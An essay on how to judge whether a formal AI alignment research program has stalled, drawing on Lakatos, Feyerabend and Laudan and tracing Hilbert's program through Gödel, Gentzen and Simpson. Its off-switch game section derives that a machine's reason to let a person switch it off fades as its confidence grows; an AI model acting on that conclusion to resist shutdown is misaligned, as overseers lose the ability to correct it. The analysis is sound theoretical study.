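# How to tell when a formal research program in AI alignment has stalled

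## What a formal research program is and how its progress is judged

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable. Most of it is experimental. Researchers train a model, test how it behaves, and change the training when it behaves badly. A smaller part is mathematical. Researchers define an ideal agent or a safety property exactly and try to prove theorems about it, hoping a proof will cover systems and situations that nobody can test yet. The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began one well-known effort of this kind, agent foundations, which studies the mathematics of idealized agents.

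Mathematical work can go on for years without a usable result, so the lack of one is, by itself, little evidence of a stall. Some theories that scientists now rely on took decades to mature, while other programs ran for decades and never gave their founders what they wanted. A program has stalled when it lastingly fails to get closer to its goal, however many papers its members publish. Deciding whether a stall justifies a pivot, meaning a deliberate move of people and money to another program, requires some account of what a program consists of and what counts as progress in it. In the 1960s and 1970s, philosophers of science argued over what counts as progress, but they mostly had physics in mind, so their answers need some adjusting for AI alignment.

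### Target, formalism and bridge assumption

A formal research program is a sustained effort to solve a problem by stating it in exact mathematical or logical terms and proving or computing results about it. It has three parts. The target is the theorem, algorithm or specification that would count as success. The formalism is the set of definitions, axioms and rules the researchers use. The bridge assumption is the claim that a result about the formal model will hold for, or help with, the real thing it models.

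*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is small enough to show all three. The target is a proof that a machine can have a reason of its own to let a person switch it off. The formalism is a game between one machine and one person. The machine has an action available that is worth some amount *u* to the person. The person knows *u*, and the machine has only probabilities for it. The machine can act at once, which is worth the average of *u*, written E[*u*]. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait. A person who knows *u* will then allow the action if *u* is positive and press the switch if *u* is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(*u*, 0)]. This can never be less than the better of the other two options:

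E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because the person blocks the action when it would be bad, so the machine does best by letting the person control the switch.

The bridge assumption here includes at least two claims, that real people allow good actions and stop bad ones and that a real AI system chooses by comparing expected payoffs in roughly this way. The proof has no bearing on whether either is true.

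Each part can fail while the others hold. A bridge assumption can be false even when every proof is correct. For example, Kepler nested the five Platonic solids inside one another to reproduce the distances of the planets from the Sun. Branahl (2024) points out in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* that those distances are an accident of how the solar system formed, so there was nothing for the geometry to explain. Branahl calls this a pseudo-problem. A program built on a pseudo-problem can advance steadily toward its target, and counting its theorems will not reveal the fault.

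### Five conditions that look alike from outside

When a formal program goes several years without a usable result, an outsider may be looking at any of five situations, which call for different responses.

| Condition | What is going on | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Target unreachable | No amount of work can reach the target as stated | A proof of impossibility whose premises match the target |
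| Cost growing too fast | Each step takes much more effort than the one before | Records of effort per result over several years |
| Overtaken by a rival | Another method does better on the program's own problems | Direct comparison on problems that the program's members chose |
| Out of time | The remaining work will take longer than the world allows | An estimate of the remaining work, and a deadline from outside |
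| Only slow | Steps in the right direction keep coming, far apart | Partial results that members named in advance, and a known obstacle that shrinks |

An impossibility proof may be the clearest evidence that a program can't reach its target, but it applies only to the target as stated. Hilbert's program, the attempt in the 1920s to secure mathematics against contradiction, ran into such a proof. Somebody still has to check whether the proof's premises match what the researchers want, and a weaker target may still be reachable. The absence of an impossibility proof is poor evidence that the target can be reached, since the people best able to find a proof are usually busy trying to reach the target.

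A slow program is easy to confuse with one in which each result takes more effort than the last, because both produce few results per year. To tell them apart, compare the effort spent per result over time, which stays roughly constant in a program that is only slow. If a program doubles its staff and its output stays level, the effort per result has doubled. If every step takes twice as much effort as the one before, the tenth takes 512 times as much as the first.

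A program's deadline depends on the world outside it, so studying the program's papers can't reveal that it has run out of time. A program that needs fifteen more years of work but has only five is out of time even if every step goes well, though without the deadline it would only be slow.

Successful research programs in mathematics can take decades. In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced the Ricci flow, an equation that evens out the curvature of a space much as heat spreads evenly through a metal bar. Richard Lipton and Ken Regan recount in *Mounting or Solving Open Problems* (2012) that Hamilton laid out the route by which Grigori Perelman eventually proved the Poincaré conjecture in three dimensions. Perelman posted the proof in 2002 and 2003. Anyone who looked only at whether the conjecture had been proved would have seen no progress in the twenty years between. But Hamilton had proved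 the result for an important class of spaces at the start, and specialists knew that the remaining obstacle was the points where the flow pinches a space and breaks down, so they could check each year whether they understood those points better.

Branahl proposes a more formal way to identify programs that deserve patience. A program is "stagnant" in a neutral sense if it has gone without empirical success for longer than is normal in its discipline, no rival is doing better, the obstacle lies outside the program, and the problem is too important to drop. The main example is particle physics. Some theories concern particles at 10¹⁵ GeV, but present colliders reach only about 10⁴ GeV, and the planned successor might reach 10⁵ GeV in about forty years. Physicists would therefore have no way to find out whether such a theory is right.

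Outside limits rarely explain why a formal program stalls, because formal work doesn't need equipment such as a collider. The remaining limits are money, which funders can supply, and human intelligence, which Branahl admits is a speculative explanation. So when a well-staffed formal program stops making progress, the first things to suspect are its target and its formalism. Branahl's requirement of importance is also less useful to a funder than to a philosopher, because it counts continued funding and large numbers of researchers as signs of importance, so a funder who used it would partly be judging the program by past grants.

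### Lakatos's test

To tell whether a program has stalled, we need a measure of progress. The most influential one comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who set it out in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). Lakatos was revising the views of Karl Popper. In the simplest version of Popper's view, scientists should drop a theory once they accept an observation that contradicts it. But good scientists often keep such theories. For eighty-five years, astronomers kept Newton's theory while accepting that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit it.

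Lakatos therefore judged whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. Each programme has a hard core, a few claims that its members agree not to give up. For Newtonians these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Each also has a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses around the core, for example about how many planets there are or how the atmosphere bends light. When a prediction fails, members change the belt, not the core.

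A good program has a positive heuristic, a plan, partly worked out in advance, for building better models. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed, point-like sun. That model contradicted his own third law, so he let both bodies move around their common center of gravity. He then added more planets, gave them size, and let them spin and pull on one another. No conflicting observation prompted the early steps. The change from points to solid balls raised mathematical difficulties that, according to Lakatos, delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. Formal work on alignment proceeds in much the same way, through a planned series of models that researchers know to be false.

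Lakatos judged a research program by how its theories are revised. A revision is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts something unexpected that the old one did not, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. He called a series of theories progressive if it is both, and degenerating if it is not. He required new predictions at every revision, but confirmation only now and then. He gave the last years of Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom as an example of degeneration. The theory's formula for the light that two-atom molecules emit contained the term *m*², and measurements contradicted the formula. Bohr's followers replaced *m*² with *m*(*m* + 1), which fitted the facts, but Lakatos considered the change a patch with no other merit.

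The off-switch model allows both kinds of revision. Its hard core is the idea that a machine will defer to people because it is unsure what they want. The assumption that people never press the wrong button belongs to the belt, and it is false. Suppose instead that the person errs with probability *e* and that the action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half. The payoffs are still +10 and −10. Waiting is now worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting at once is worth 10(2*p* − 1), so waiting is better only while *e* is less than 1 − *p*. The machine therefore gains by deferring only if the person makes mistakes less often than the machine would by going ahead. A machine that is 99 percent sure of itself gains nothing by deferring to a person who errs 2 percent of the time. This revision removes an unrealistic assumption and also shows that the reason to defer fades as the machine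 grows more confident, an unwelcome consequence that the first version did not show.

An easier repair is to define the value of an action as whatever the person's button press indicates. Mistakes are then impossible by definition, and the original theorem holds again. But nobody has learned anything from the change, and Lakatos would have counted it as degenerating.

### Progress without experiments

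Counting true predictions is a poor way to judge a program that makes none. Lakatos had faced this difficulty before he wrote about physics, in *Changes in the Problem of Inductive Logic* (1968, reprinted by Cambridge University Press in 1978). The essay examines Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a logic that would measure how strongly evidence supports a scientific theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes what Lakatos thought had gone wrong. Carnap's original problem broke up into smaller ones. He solved some of these, and the rest broke up again. The program looked healthy to the people in it because they always had something to solve, but it ended in technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn.

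For such cases Lakatos compared the problems that researchers end up solving with the one they started from. He called the shift progressive if the new problems are more interesting than the original and degenerating if they are less interesting. In the extreme case, researchers solve only problems that they created along the way. Insiders tend to miss the change, according to the 1968 essay, because a successful program supplies dozens of technical puzzles at any time, and people absorbed in them stop asking how much of the original problem they have solved. Lakatos recommended pausing now and then to check.

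"Interesting" is a vague criterion, but an amendment by Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos on his last paper, makes it more precise. Lakatos had at first given credit mainly for predicting facts that nobody knew. By that standard, Einstein's general theory of relativity got no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about the discrepancy for decades. Zahar proposed that a known fact should also count if the program's hard core wasn't devised to explain it. Mercury's orbit therefore counts, because Einstein had designed his theory to solve other problems.

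This version also applies to mathematics, where people usually know about a problem long before anyone solves it. There, the sign of progress is that a formalism solves problems it was not designed to solve. A new formalism's first success should therefore count for little, because its definitions were chosen with that success in mind. For example, the off-switch game contains a well-informed person, an uncertain machine and a switch because the off-switch theorem requires them.

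Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics, *Proofs and Refutations*, shows the difference between good and bad revisions where no experiment is possible. Euler conjectured that for every polyhedron the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame, with a tunnel through the middle, gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. One response is to call solids without tunnels "normal" and claim the formula only for those. This protects the claim from the counterexample, but the claim now covers fewer solids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that repeating this move leads toward the empty statement that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds.

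The other response is to look for a relation that also covers the awkward cases, and mathematicians found one. For a solid with a single outer surface and no holes in its faces, the sum is 2 − 2*g*, where *g* is the number of tunnels (zero for the cube and one for the frame). The same sum later helped mathematicians classify surfaces in general, a very different problem from counting the corners of solids.

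The amended test has two weak points. First, researchers can search afterward for an outside problem that their formalism happens to solve, so it matters who posed the problem and when. Second, an alignment program may produce good theorems in logic or probability without getting closer to its own goal. Lakatos was willing to credit a program for the mathematics it stimulated, as Newton's had stimulated the calculus. Such theorems are real achievements, but whether they justify another grant depends on whether the funder was paying for logic or for safer AI.

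### How long to wait

Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, argued in the same 1970 volume that Lakatos's standards work with hindsight, and that what looks like degeneration may turn out to be the start of a much longer advance. He concluded that the standards have practical force only when combined with a time limit. But any limit would be arbitrary, and open to the criticism Lakatos had made of Popper for condemning theories too early. Feyerabend asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

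Lakatos's own examples strengthen the objection. The kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat by the motion of atoms, seemed to trail its rival for decades, and an impatient judge would have ended work on it. It overtook its rival only in 1905, with the explanation of Brownian motion, the jitter of small particles in a fluid.

Lakatos replied in a note to his 1971 essay *The History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*. He wrote that Feyerabend had confused appraising a program with advising people what to do. In Lakatos's view, one may rationally stay with a degenerating program until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards, but one may not deny its poor public record. Taking a gamble is perfectly rational, he argued, and "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk." Elsewhere in the essay he asked that the scores of rival programs be displayed publicly at all times.

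He also said that editors should refuse papers from people who stay with a degenerating program and that research foundations should refuse them money, which would mostly leave them to continue in private. He granted that such decisions take common sense and that there must be room for appeal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an article revised in June 2026, presents Lakatos as declining to advise scientists or grant-giving agencies. It reports Feyerabend's retort that a police force which can appraise people but never arrest them is no police force, and describes the dilemma as unsolved. The 1971 note shows that Lakatos did tell funders what to do at least once. That advice answers the charge that his standards are empty, but exposes him to the charge that they would end programs capable of recovery.

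A case from Lakatos's own circle shows the danger of cutting off a program because it seems to be degenerating. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, argued that the program explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of massive rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental program took the lead. A foundation that had followed Lakatos's advice in 1974 would have stopped funding it.

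The demand for an open record is the part of the reply that holds up best. For a formal program, this record would include a dated statement of the target, a list of what members expect to prove and by when, and a note of which problem each revision solved and who had posed it. It would give whoever sets a time limit something to apply the limit to, and make it harder to redefine the target quietly after a setback, though it does not determine how long to wait.

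Branahl declines to set one time limit for all of science but thinks that most disciplines have a rough sense of when success is overdue, and offers the remaining lifetime of a theory's founders as a cautious estimate. Physicists studying quantum gravity can work on that timescale, but it is too long for alignment researchers who want a theorem to bear on systems that companies will build in the next few years. These researchers can better base a time limit on when they need the result than on the customs of their discipline.

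### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

Part of the quarrel between Lakatos and Feyerabend comes from using a single verdict to decide both whether to accept a theory and whether to pursue it. Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, separated these questions in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true and relying on it, while pursuing it means working on it to see what it yields. A scientist can reasonably pursue a theory that it would be foolish to accept.

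Laudan judged whether to accept or pursue a line of research by the problems it solves. Its standing rises with the number and importance of those problems and falls with the number and importance of its failures. Because he counted conceptual failures, such as contradictions, vague terms and clashes with other well-supported theories, as well as wrong predictions, his measure is easier to use on formal work than Lakatos's original test. He recommended accepting the line of research with the best standing to date and pursuing the one with the highest rate of progress, however low its standing.

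Suppose an established approach has solved forty problems and solves one more a year, while a new one has solved six similarly important problems and solves three more a year. Laudan would advise relying on the first and working on the second. He thought this explained episodes that otherwise look irrational. Talented people took up Galileo's physics and John Dalton's atomic chemistry, though both began with far fewer solved problems than their established rivals, because both were progressing quickly.

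The distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it separates two decisions about formal alignment work. A developer who wants to cite a theorem as a reason to believe that a system is safe is asking others to accept a claim, so the bridge assumption must meet a high standard. A funder choosing whether to pay for another three years is deciding whether the work is worth pursuing. The funder can reasonably object that progress has stopped, even if the program's past work was distinguished, but not that the theory is unfinished or its models are crude.

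Measuring the rate is harder than Laudan's rule suggests. Someone has to judge how much each problem matters, and the people who know the problems best usually belong to the program. New programs also tend to solve their easiest problems first, so their early results make them look better than they are when compared with an older rival. The rate also depends on the period chosen, so Feyerabend's objection still applies on a smaller scale. A sound program that produces one major result every eight years on average will produce none in most two-year periods. Laudan's rule also ranks programs without settling how to divide researchers among them. If every geometer had worked wherever results were coming fastest, nobody might have pursued Hamilton's route for much of the 1990s.

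## Hilbert's program and the proof that its goal was unreachable

Judging a program by its rate of progress means guessing about work that nobody has done yet. A proof that the goal is unreachable removes some of the guesswork, and Hilbert's program is a famous example. In 1921 the German mathematician David Hilbert proposed a way to put all of mathematics on a secure footing, and some of the best logicians of the time spent a decade on it. In 1930 Kurt Gödel found a theorem that most logicians take to show that the plan could not work, but research that descends from the program continues today.

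### What Hilbert wanted to prove

Hilbert developed his program in response to an attack on the methods of mathematics. In 1902 Bertrand Russell published a contradiction in the logical system that Gottlob Frege had built as a foundation for arithmetic. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer wanted mathematicians to give up much of their reasoning about infinite collections, and Hermann Weyl, Hilbert's most distinguished former student, joined him. *Hilbert's Program Revisited* (Raatikainen 2003) notes that Hilbert expected mathematics to lose a large part of analysis, the theory behind calculus, under these restrictions, along with some of his own results.

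The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* describes a goal with two parts. Mathematicians would first write classical mathematics as a formal system, a fixed list of axioms and rules so exact that anyone could check a proof without understanding what it was about. They would then prove the system consistent, meaning that no proof in it ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The consistency proof could use only what Hilbert called finitary methods, which he expected even Brouwer and Weyl to accept.

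Finitary reasoning deals with finite strings of symbols that a person can inspect in full. Hilbert treated numbers as rows of strokes, so 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 means that writing 11 and then 111 gives the same row as writing 111 and then 11. The statement that some prime lies between *p* + 1 and *p*! + 1 is also finitary once *p* is given, because it abbreviates a finite list of checks. For *p* = 5, the candidates run from 6 to 121, and 7 is prime. Mackereth (2024), in *The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Dialectica Translation*, contrasts this with the statement that there is a prime greater than 10^(10^100). That statement is true, but as worded it puts no upper limit on the search, so it is not finitary.

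Hilbert also allowed general laws such as 1 + *n* = *n* + 1, as long as they are read as rules that give a checkable statement for any given number. Consistency has the same form, because it gives a checkable statement for any given sequence of formulas, namely that the sequence is not a proof of 0 = 1.

A finitary consistency proof would have justified the infinite methods. Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, finds the argument for this in a paper Hilbert published in 1928. Suppose somebody uses infinite sets to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the claim were false, some particular number would be an exception, and a finite calculation would confirm it. The formal system can reproduce every such calculation, so it would contain proofs both that this number is an exception and that no number is. A consistent system can't contain both proofs, so the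 claim must be true. Mathematicians could then keep using infinite sets as a convenience, much as they use imaginary numbers to prove facts about real ones.

In *Proof-Theoretic Reduction as a Philosopher's Tool*, Hofweber separates the program's technical part, the consistency proof, from its philosophical part, which had to show why such a proof would answer the questions that motivated the program. Hilbert probably thought the philosophical part was nearly finished. But Brouwer rejected the program's bridge assumption, that a consistency proof would answer those questions. In a 1925 passage that Mackereth quotes, Brouwer granted that Hilbert's side might well find a consistency proof, but held that an incorrect theory remains incorrect even if no contradiction ever refutes it, just as a criminal policy remains criminal even if no court can stop it. Raatikainen concludes that even complete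 success would have done less to answer Brouwer's camp than Hilbert's school believed. The bridge assumption was therefore in dispute years before anyone had reason to doubt that the target could be reached.

### Progress and trouble before 1930

Hilbert planned to work through stronger and stronger systems, proving each one consistent before extending it. Zach (2001), in *The Practice of Finitism*, reconstructs the plan from lecture notes of 1922 and 1923. The plan had eight stages, from the logic of "and", "or" and "not" through elementary arithmetic to analysis and set theory. Hilbert and his assistant Paul Bernays had finished the first stage by 1918, and by 1923 they had given or sketched proofs for the next two. The hard part began with the words "all" and "there is", which let a system refer to infinitely many numbers at once.

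Hilbert had a trial-and-error method for formal proofs that use a phrase like "some number with property A" without naming the number. The method first replaces the phrase everywhere with 0 and checks the resulting calculations. If one fails, it is because another number in the proof, say 7, has the property and 0 does not. Replacing the phrase with 7 instead makes every step correct. The result is a proof about particular numbers, which can't end in 0 = 1. When a proof contains several of these phrases, one inside another, correcting one replacement can spoil another, so someone has to prove that the corrections eventually stop.

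In a 1924 dissertation, Wilhelm Ackermann, a student of Hilbert's, tried to prove that a system meant to cover analysis was free from contradiction. Hilbert recommended Ackermann for a fellowship from the International Education Board, writing that Ackermann had shown the use of "all" and "there is" to be free from contradiction "in the most general case". The Board paid for half a year in Cambridge. But in the page proofs, Ackermann added a footnote limiting which functions could replace a variable. In 1927 John von Neumann pointed out that this limit ruled out defining a set by reference to a totality that includes the set itself, which is common in ordinary analysis. Weyl had wanted to restrict mathematics in this way, and Hilbert had rejected the idea.

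Repairs took up the next few years. Ackermann wrote to Bernays that he had reduced the problem to a theorem about numbers, but that the theorem seemed just as hard. Von Neumann published a correct proof for a system without the axiom of induction, the principle that carries a result from each number to the next. Ackermann then devised a second proof, and in April 1927 Bernays wrote that he had thought it through and believed it correct. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna in 1928, Hilbert mistakenly announced that Ackermann and von Neumann had established the consistency of number theory and that only "an elementary finiteness theorem" remained for analysis.

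An alert outsider could have taken some of this as a warning. Ackermann's result covered less by the time it was published, much as Euler's formula covers less when someone restricts it to "normal" solids. But the letters about the remaining theorem were private, so a funder would have had only the footnote and von Neumann's comment on it.

Specialists could also have questioned the countdown Ackermann used to show that calculations in one of his weaker systems always stop. It was more elaborate than ordinary counting. In its simplest form, it works on pairs of numbers. Each step either lowers the second number, or lowers the first and replaces the second with any number, so (2, 3) may lead to (2, 2) and then to (1, 1000). The countdown can be very long, but it has to end because the first number can fall only a limited number of times. Ackermann needed a far longer version. A reader might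 have guessed that stronger systems would require still longer countdowns, and asked at what point these would stop being finitary. Zach finds no record that Hilbert or Bernays objected.

The record up to 1930 justified doubting Hilbert's timetable and demanding that somebody outside the group check the proofs, but it did not justify giving up the goal, because nothing in it showed that the goal was unreachable. Mathematicians often publish flawed proofs of true theorems and mend them later, and von Neumann had already mended part of this one. Bernays went through Ackermann's second proof repeatedly without seeing the gap. Von Neumann found it in March 1931, after Gödel's theorem had given him a reason to look. He showed by an example that the number of corrections can depend on the numbers substituted along the way, which Ackermann's argument had not allowed for.

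### Gödel's second theorem, step by step

Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930 and the second in an abstract that October. He had been trying to prove the consistency of analysis himself. Both theorems apply to consistent formal systems that contain enough arithmetic and whose proofs a machine could check. A system proves a sentence if the sentence can be derived from the system's axioms using its rules. The argument for the second theorem, slightly simplified, has five steps.

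1. Give every symbol a number and combine these into one number for each formula. Let the symbol 0 have the code 1, the equals sign the code 2 and the symbol 1 the code 3. The formula 0 = 1 then becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250, and anyone can recover the formula by factoring 2,250 into primes. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number in a similar way.

2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so "*x* is the number of a proof of formula number *y*" can be written as a statement of arithmetic, Pr(*x*, *y*). Formula *y* is provable if some *x* satisfies Pr(*x*, *y*), and logicians call this condition on *y* the provability predicate. The system is consistent if no *x* satisfies Pr(*x*, 2250). Call that last sentence Con.

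3. Construct a sentence G that is equivalent to "G is not provable". Start with the formula "putting the number *n* into formula number *n* gives something unprovable". This formula has a number of its own, say *k*. Put *k* into it. The result is a sentence about what one gets by putting *k* into formula number *k*, which is that same sentence.

4. Suppose that the system proved G. The proof would have a number, and the system could verify it by calculation and so prove that G is provable. But G is equivalent to the claim that G is not provable, so the system would contain a contradiction. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, which means that G is true. This is the core of the first theorem.

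5. The reasoning in step 4 is elementary, so the system can reproduce it and prove "if Con, then G". If the system also proved Con, it would prove G, and step 4 rules that out. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove Con.

Hilbert wanted a consistency proof that used only a small, safe part of mathematics. A system's proof of its own consistency would have reassured nobody, since an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including Con, the sentence that expresses its consistency. But if the whole system can't prove Con, no part of it can either.

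The fifth step depends on how one writes the provability predicate. Roughly, the system must be able to prove that the consequences of provable sentences are provable, and that if a sentence is provable, its provability is also provable. Hilbert and Bernays later stated three such conditions. These also lead to Löb's theorem, which is an obstacle for AI agents that reason about their successors. The philosopher Michael Detlefsen argued that a defender of Hilbert could choose a different predicate. One candidate, from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, counts a proof of a sentence only if no proof with a smaller number establishes the sentence's negation. With that definition, ordinary arithmetic proves that 0 = 1 is unprovable.

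Raatikainen explains that Rosser's version of the test does not help because every theory without an explicit contradiction among its axioms passes it, including Frege's theory, in which Russell found a contradiction. The new goal is therefore easy to reach, but reaching it would not show whether a theory is safe to use. Lakatos would have recognized the change of goal as a degenerating repair.

### The premise that finitary methods fit inside the system

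Gödel's theorem is about proofs inside a formal system, whereas Hilbert had asked for a finitary proof. The theorem rules out such a proof only if the system can reproduce every finitary method. Nobody could prove in 1931 that the system could do this, because Hilbert had given examples of finitary reasoning but no general definition.

The people closest to the program disagreed about whether Gödel's result made its goal unreachable. Von Neumann was certain that it did. In his 1931 paper, Gödel left open whether some finitary methods lay outside the systems he had studied. Bernays wrote to Gödel in January 1931 that he regarded the matter "in no way as settled". In April he was still puzzled because he could not find which step of Ackermann's proof the formal system was unable to reproduce.

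These doubts had mostly faded by about 1934. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all logicians have since agreed that Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, can reproduce every method that Hilbert's school accepted as finitary before Gödel. Gödel had informally convinced himself of this by 1933. According to the encyclopedia's *Did the Incompleteness Theorems Refute Hilbert's Program?*, he gave most of the credit for settling the question to Alan Turing's 1937 work on mechanical computation, which made the notion of a formal system precise.

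Philosophers still disagree about how far finitary reasoning extends. William Tait's widely accepted answer is primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a weak system about functions that a computer could calculate using only loops whose lengths are fixed before they start. Charles Parsons admits less, while Georg Kreisel admits more, up to the full strength of PA. Finitary methods stay within PA on all three accounts, so none of them allows a finitary proof that PA is consistent.

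### How the program's members responded

Von Neumann, who was in the audience at Königsberg, was the quickest to see what Gödel's first incompleteness theorem meant for Hilbert's program. He worked out the second theorem on his own and wrote to Gödel, who had already proved it.

Hilbert had largely stopped working on foundations by then. In 1931 he proposed a new rule for arithmetic, which lets one assert a general law after showing by finitary means that every instance holds. No machine could check every use of such a rule, so Gödel's theorem would not apply to a system that contained it. Bernays considered this as one way to avoid the theorem, though there is serious doubt about whether the rule is itself finitary.

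Bernays kept working, but he now looked for methods a little stronger than finitary ones that might still deserve trust. He also wrote both volumes of *Grundlagen der Mathematik* (1934 and 1939), which appeared under his name and Hilbert's. His search began to look promising in 1933, when Gödel and the German logician Gerhard Gentzen independently showed that any contradiction in classical arithmetic would produce one in the arithmetic that Brouwer's followers accepted. Hilbert's school had assumed until then that Brouwer's methods and finitary methods were the same. The result showed that Brouwer's methods were stronger, and so lay between finitary reasoning and the full use of the infinite.

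Gentzen went furthest in this direction, and in 1936 he published a proof that PA is consistent.

### What Gentzen assumed and what he gained

Gentzen's proof uses the same kind of countdown as Ackermann's dissertation, but a longer one. Logicians measure the length of such countdowns with infinite numbers called ordinals. The countdown on pairs has length ω², where ω is the first infinite ordinal, and Ackermann's has length ω^(ω^ω). Gentzen's has length ε₀, the first ordinal beyond all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Though the ordinals are infinite, the steps involve only finite strings of symbols.

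Gentzen assigned each proof in PA a place in this countdown. He then gave rules for simplifying a proof and showed that every simplification moves it to a lower place. If every countdown of this kind ends, then every proof can be simplified to a form that plainly can't yield 0 = 1, and PA is consistent.

Apart from the claim that these countdowns end, the argument is finitary. Gentzen showed in 1943 that PA can prove this claim for every length below ε₀ but not for ε₀ itself. His proof therefore went only just beyond what PA can prove, and he had found exactly how far beyond it a proof has to go. Logicians have since measured many stronger systems in the same way. In 1940 Ackermann used the longer countdown to give a correct version of his own earlier proof for arithmetic.

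It is less clear that Gentzen made arithmetic any more secure. In a 1938 lecture that Mackereth discusses, Gödel said that a consistency proof meant to improve the foundations of mathematics must rely either on a proper part of the system in question or on something more evident than that system. The second theorem rules out relying on a proper part. Against relying on something more evident, Mackereth argues that practically everyone already believes PA is consistent, and that any constructive system able to prove this will be just as complicated.

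Gentzen called his principle "indisputable". Simpson (1988), in *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program*, replies that it is in no sense finitary, and that work of this kind has great scientific value but does not contribute to Hilbert's program. The boundary is not quite so clear, since Hilbert's own circle had accepted Ackermann's infinite countdown. But the difficulty grows with the strength of the system. The logician Solomon Feferman observed in 1988 that as the ordinals become more complicated, a consistency proof means less to anyone except specialists.

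### What survived

Much of modern logic came out of the program. Gentzen's methods became the basis of proof theory, the mathematical study of proofs. Hilbert's school had also asked for a mechanical procedure for deciding whether any given formula of basic logic is valid. Alonzo Church and Turing proved that none exists. To do so, they had to define a mechanical procedure exactly, and computability theory grew from their definitions.

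These successes were on problems other than the one Hilbert set. The American logician Stephen Simpson returned to Hilbert's problem and narrowed it. He kept the restriction to finitary methods, which he identified with PRA, and asked how much of infinite mathematics those methods can justify.

His main example is WKL₀, a system the logician Harvey Friedman had defined in 1976. It contains all of PRA and adds, among other axioms, the principle that every infinite tree that forks at most two ways at each point contains an infinite path. Following such a path means choosing, at every fork, a branch that goes on forever, and no finite inspection can show which branch does. The principle therefore makes real use of the infinite, of the kind Hilbert wanted to defend.

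In 1977 Friedman proved a theorem about which arithmetical statements follow from this system. A Π⁰₂ sentence has the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that A(*x*, *y*)", where a calculation can check A for any given pair of numbers. "For every number there is a larger prime" is an example. Friedman's theorem is that

if WKL₀ proves a Π⁰₂ sentence, then PRA proves it too.

Wilfried Sieg later gave an explicit procedure for converting the proofs, and PRA can prove that the procedure works. Anyone who accepts finitary reasoning can therefore use WKL₀ to obtain such sentences without worrying about the infinite path. In particular, a contradiction in WKL₀ would yield one in PRA. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because PRA proves only that if PRA is consistent, so is WKL₀.

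A good deal of ordinary mathematics can be proved in WKL₀, including that a continuous function on a closed, bounded rectangle has a maximum and that a large class of differential equations have solutions near a starting point. The usual textbook proof for differential equations relies on the Ascoli lemma, which WKL₀ can't prove, so Simpson had to find a harder proof that avoids it. He estimated that at least 85 percent of existing mathematics fits into WKL₀ or similar systems, though he gave examples and no count. Some standard theorems can't be given a finitary reduction. One is the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which says that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence and requires axioms at least as strong as PA.

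Some other parts of mathematics contain too little arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply. The axioms for adding, multiplying and comparing real numbers, which cover elementary algebra and geometry, can't define the whole numbers, so the coding in Gödel's first step can't be carried out. Simpson's 1999 mailing-list post *Hilbert's program and RCF* quotes Friedman's report that PRA proves these axioms consistent, which is the result Hilbert had asked for, though only for this one theory.

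### What an impossibility result ends

According to Raatikainen, almost everyone came to believe after 1931 that Hilbert's program was dead. Simpson called that judgment "premature to say the least". Zach reports that many proof theorists see themselves as still working on the program. Philosophers still argue over Simpson's results, which are one of two case studies in Eastaugh's *Computational reverse mathematics* (2018).

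Researchers can keep a program's name after changing its target, so how much the later work served the original purpose is a better test than whether papers kept appearing for decades. Hilbert wanted to show skeptics, by methods they already accepted, that infinite mathematics would not lead them into error. Simpson's results do this for part of mathematics. Gentzen's proof covers all of arithmetic, but a skeptic has to accept a new principle first. Computability theory was more valuable to the world than either, but it did nothing for the original purpose. Raatikainen and Simpson both accept that the program as Hilbert stated it was over, but some of what he wanted was still achievable.

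A foundation funding the search for a finitary proof that all of mathematics is consistent should have stopped around 1934, once logicians agreed that finitary methods fit inside PA. A foundation that wanted to learn what proofs can do, and that might have been supporting the same people, had good reason to continue, since the years after 1931 were among the most productive in the history of logic.

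An impossibility proof also shows researchers what they could change, since dropping any of its premises might avoid the result. Gentzen changed the permitted methods, Simpson limited the goal to part of mathematics, and Friedman's result on algebra and geometry concerns a theory with too little arithmetic for the theorem to apply. Rosser's predicate also avoids the theorem, but in a worthless way. The theorem doesn't show which changes are worthwhile, so someone has to check whether the new target still serves the purpose of the original one.

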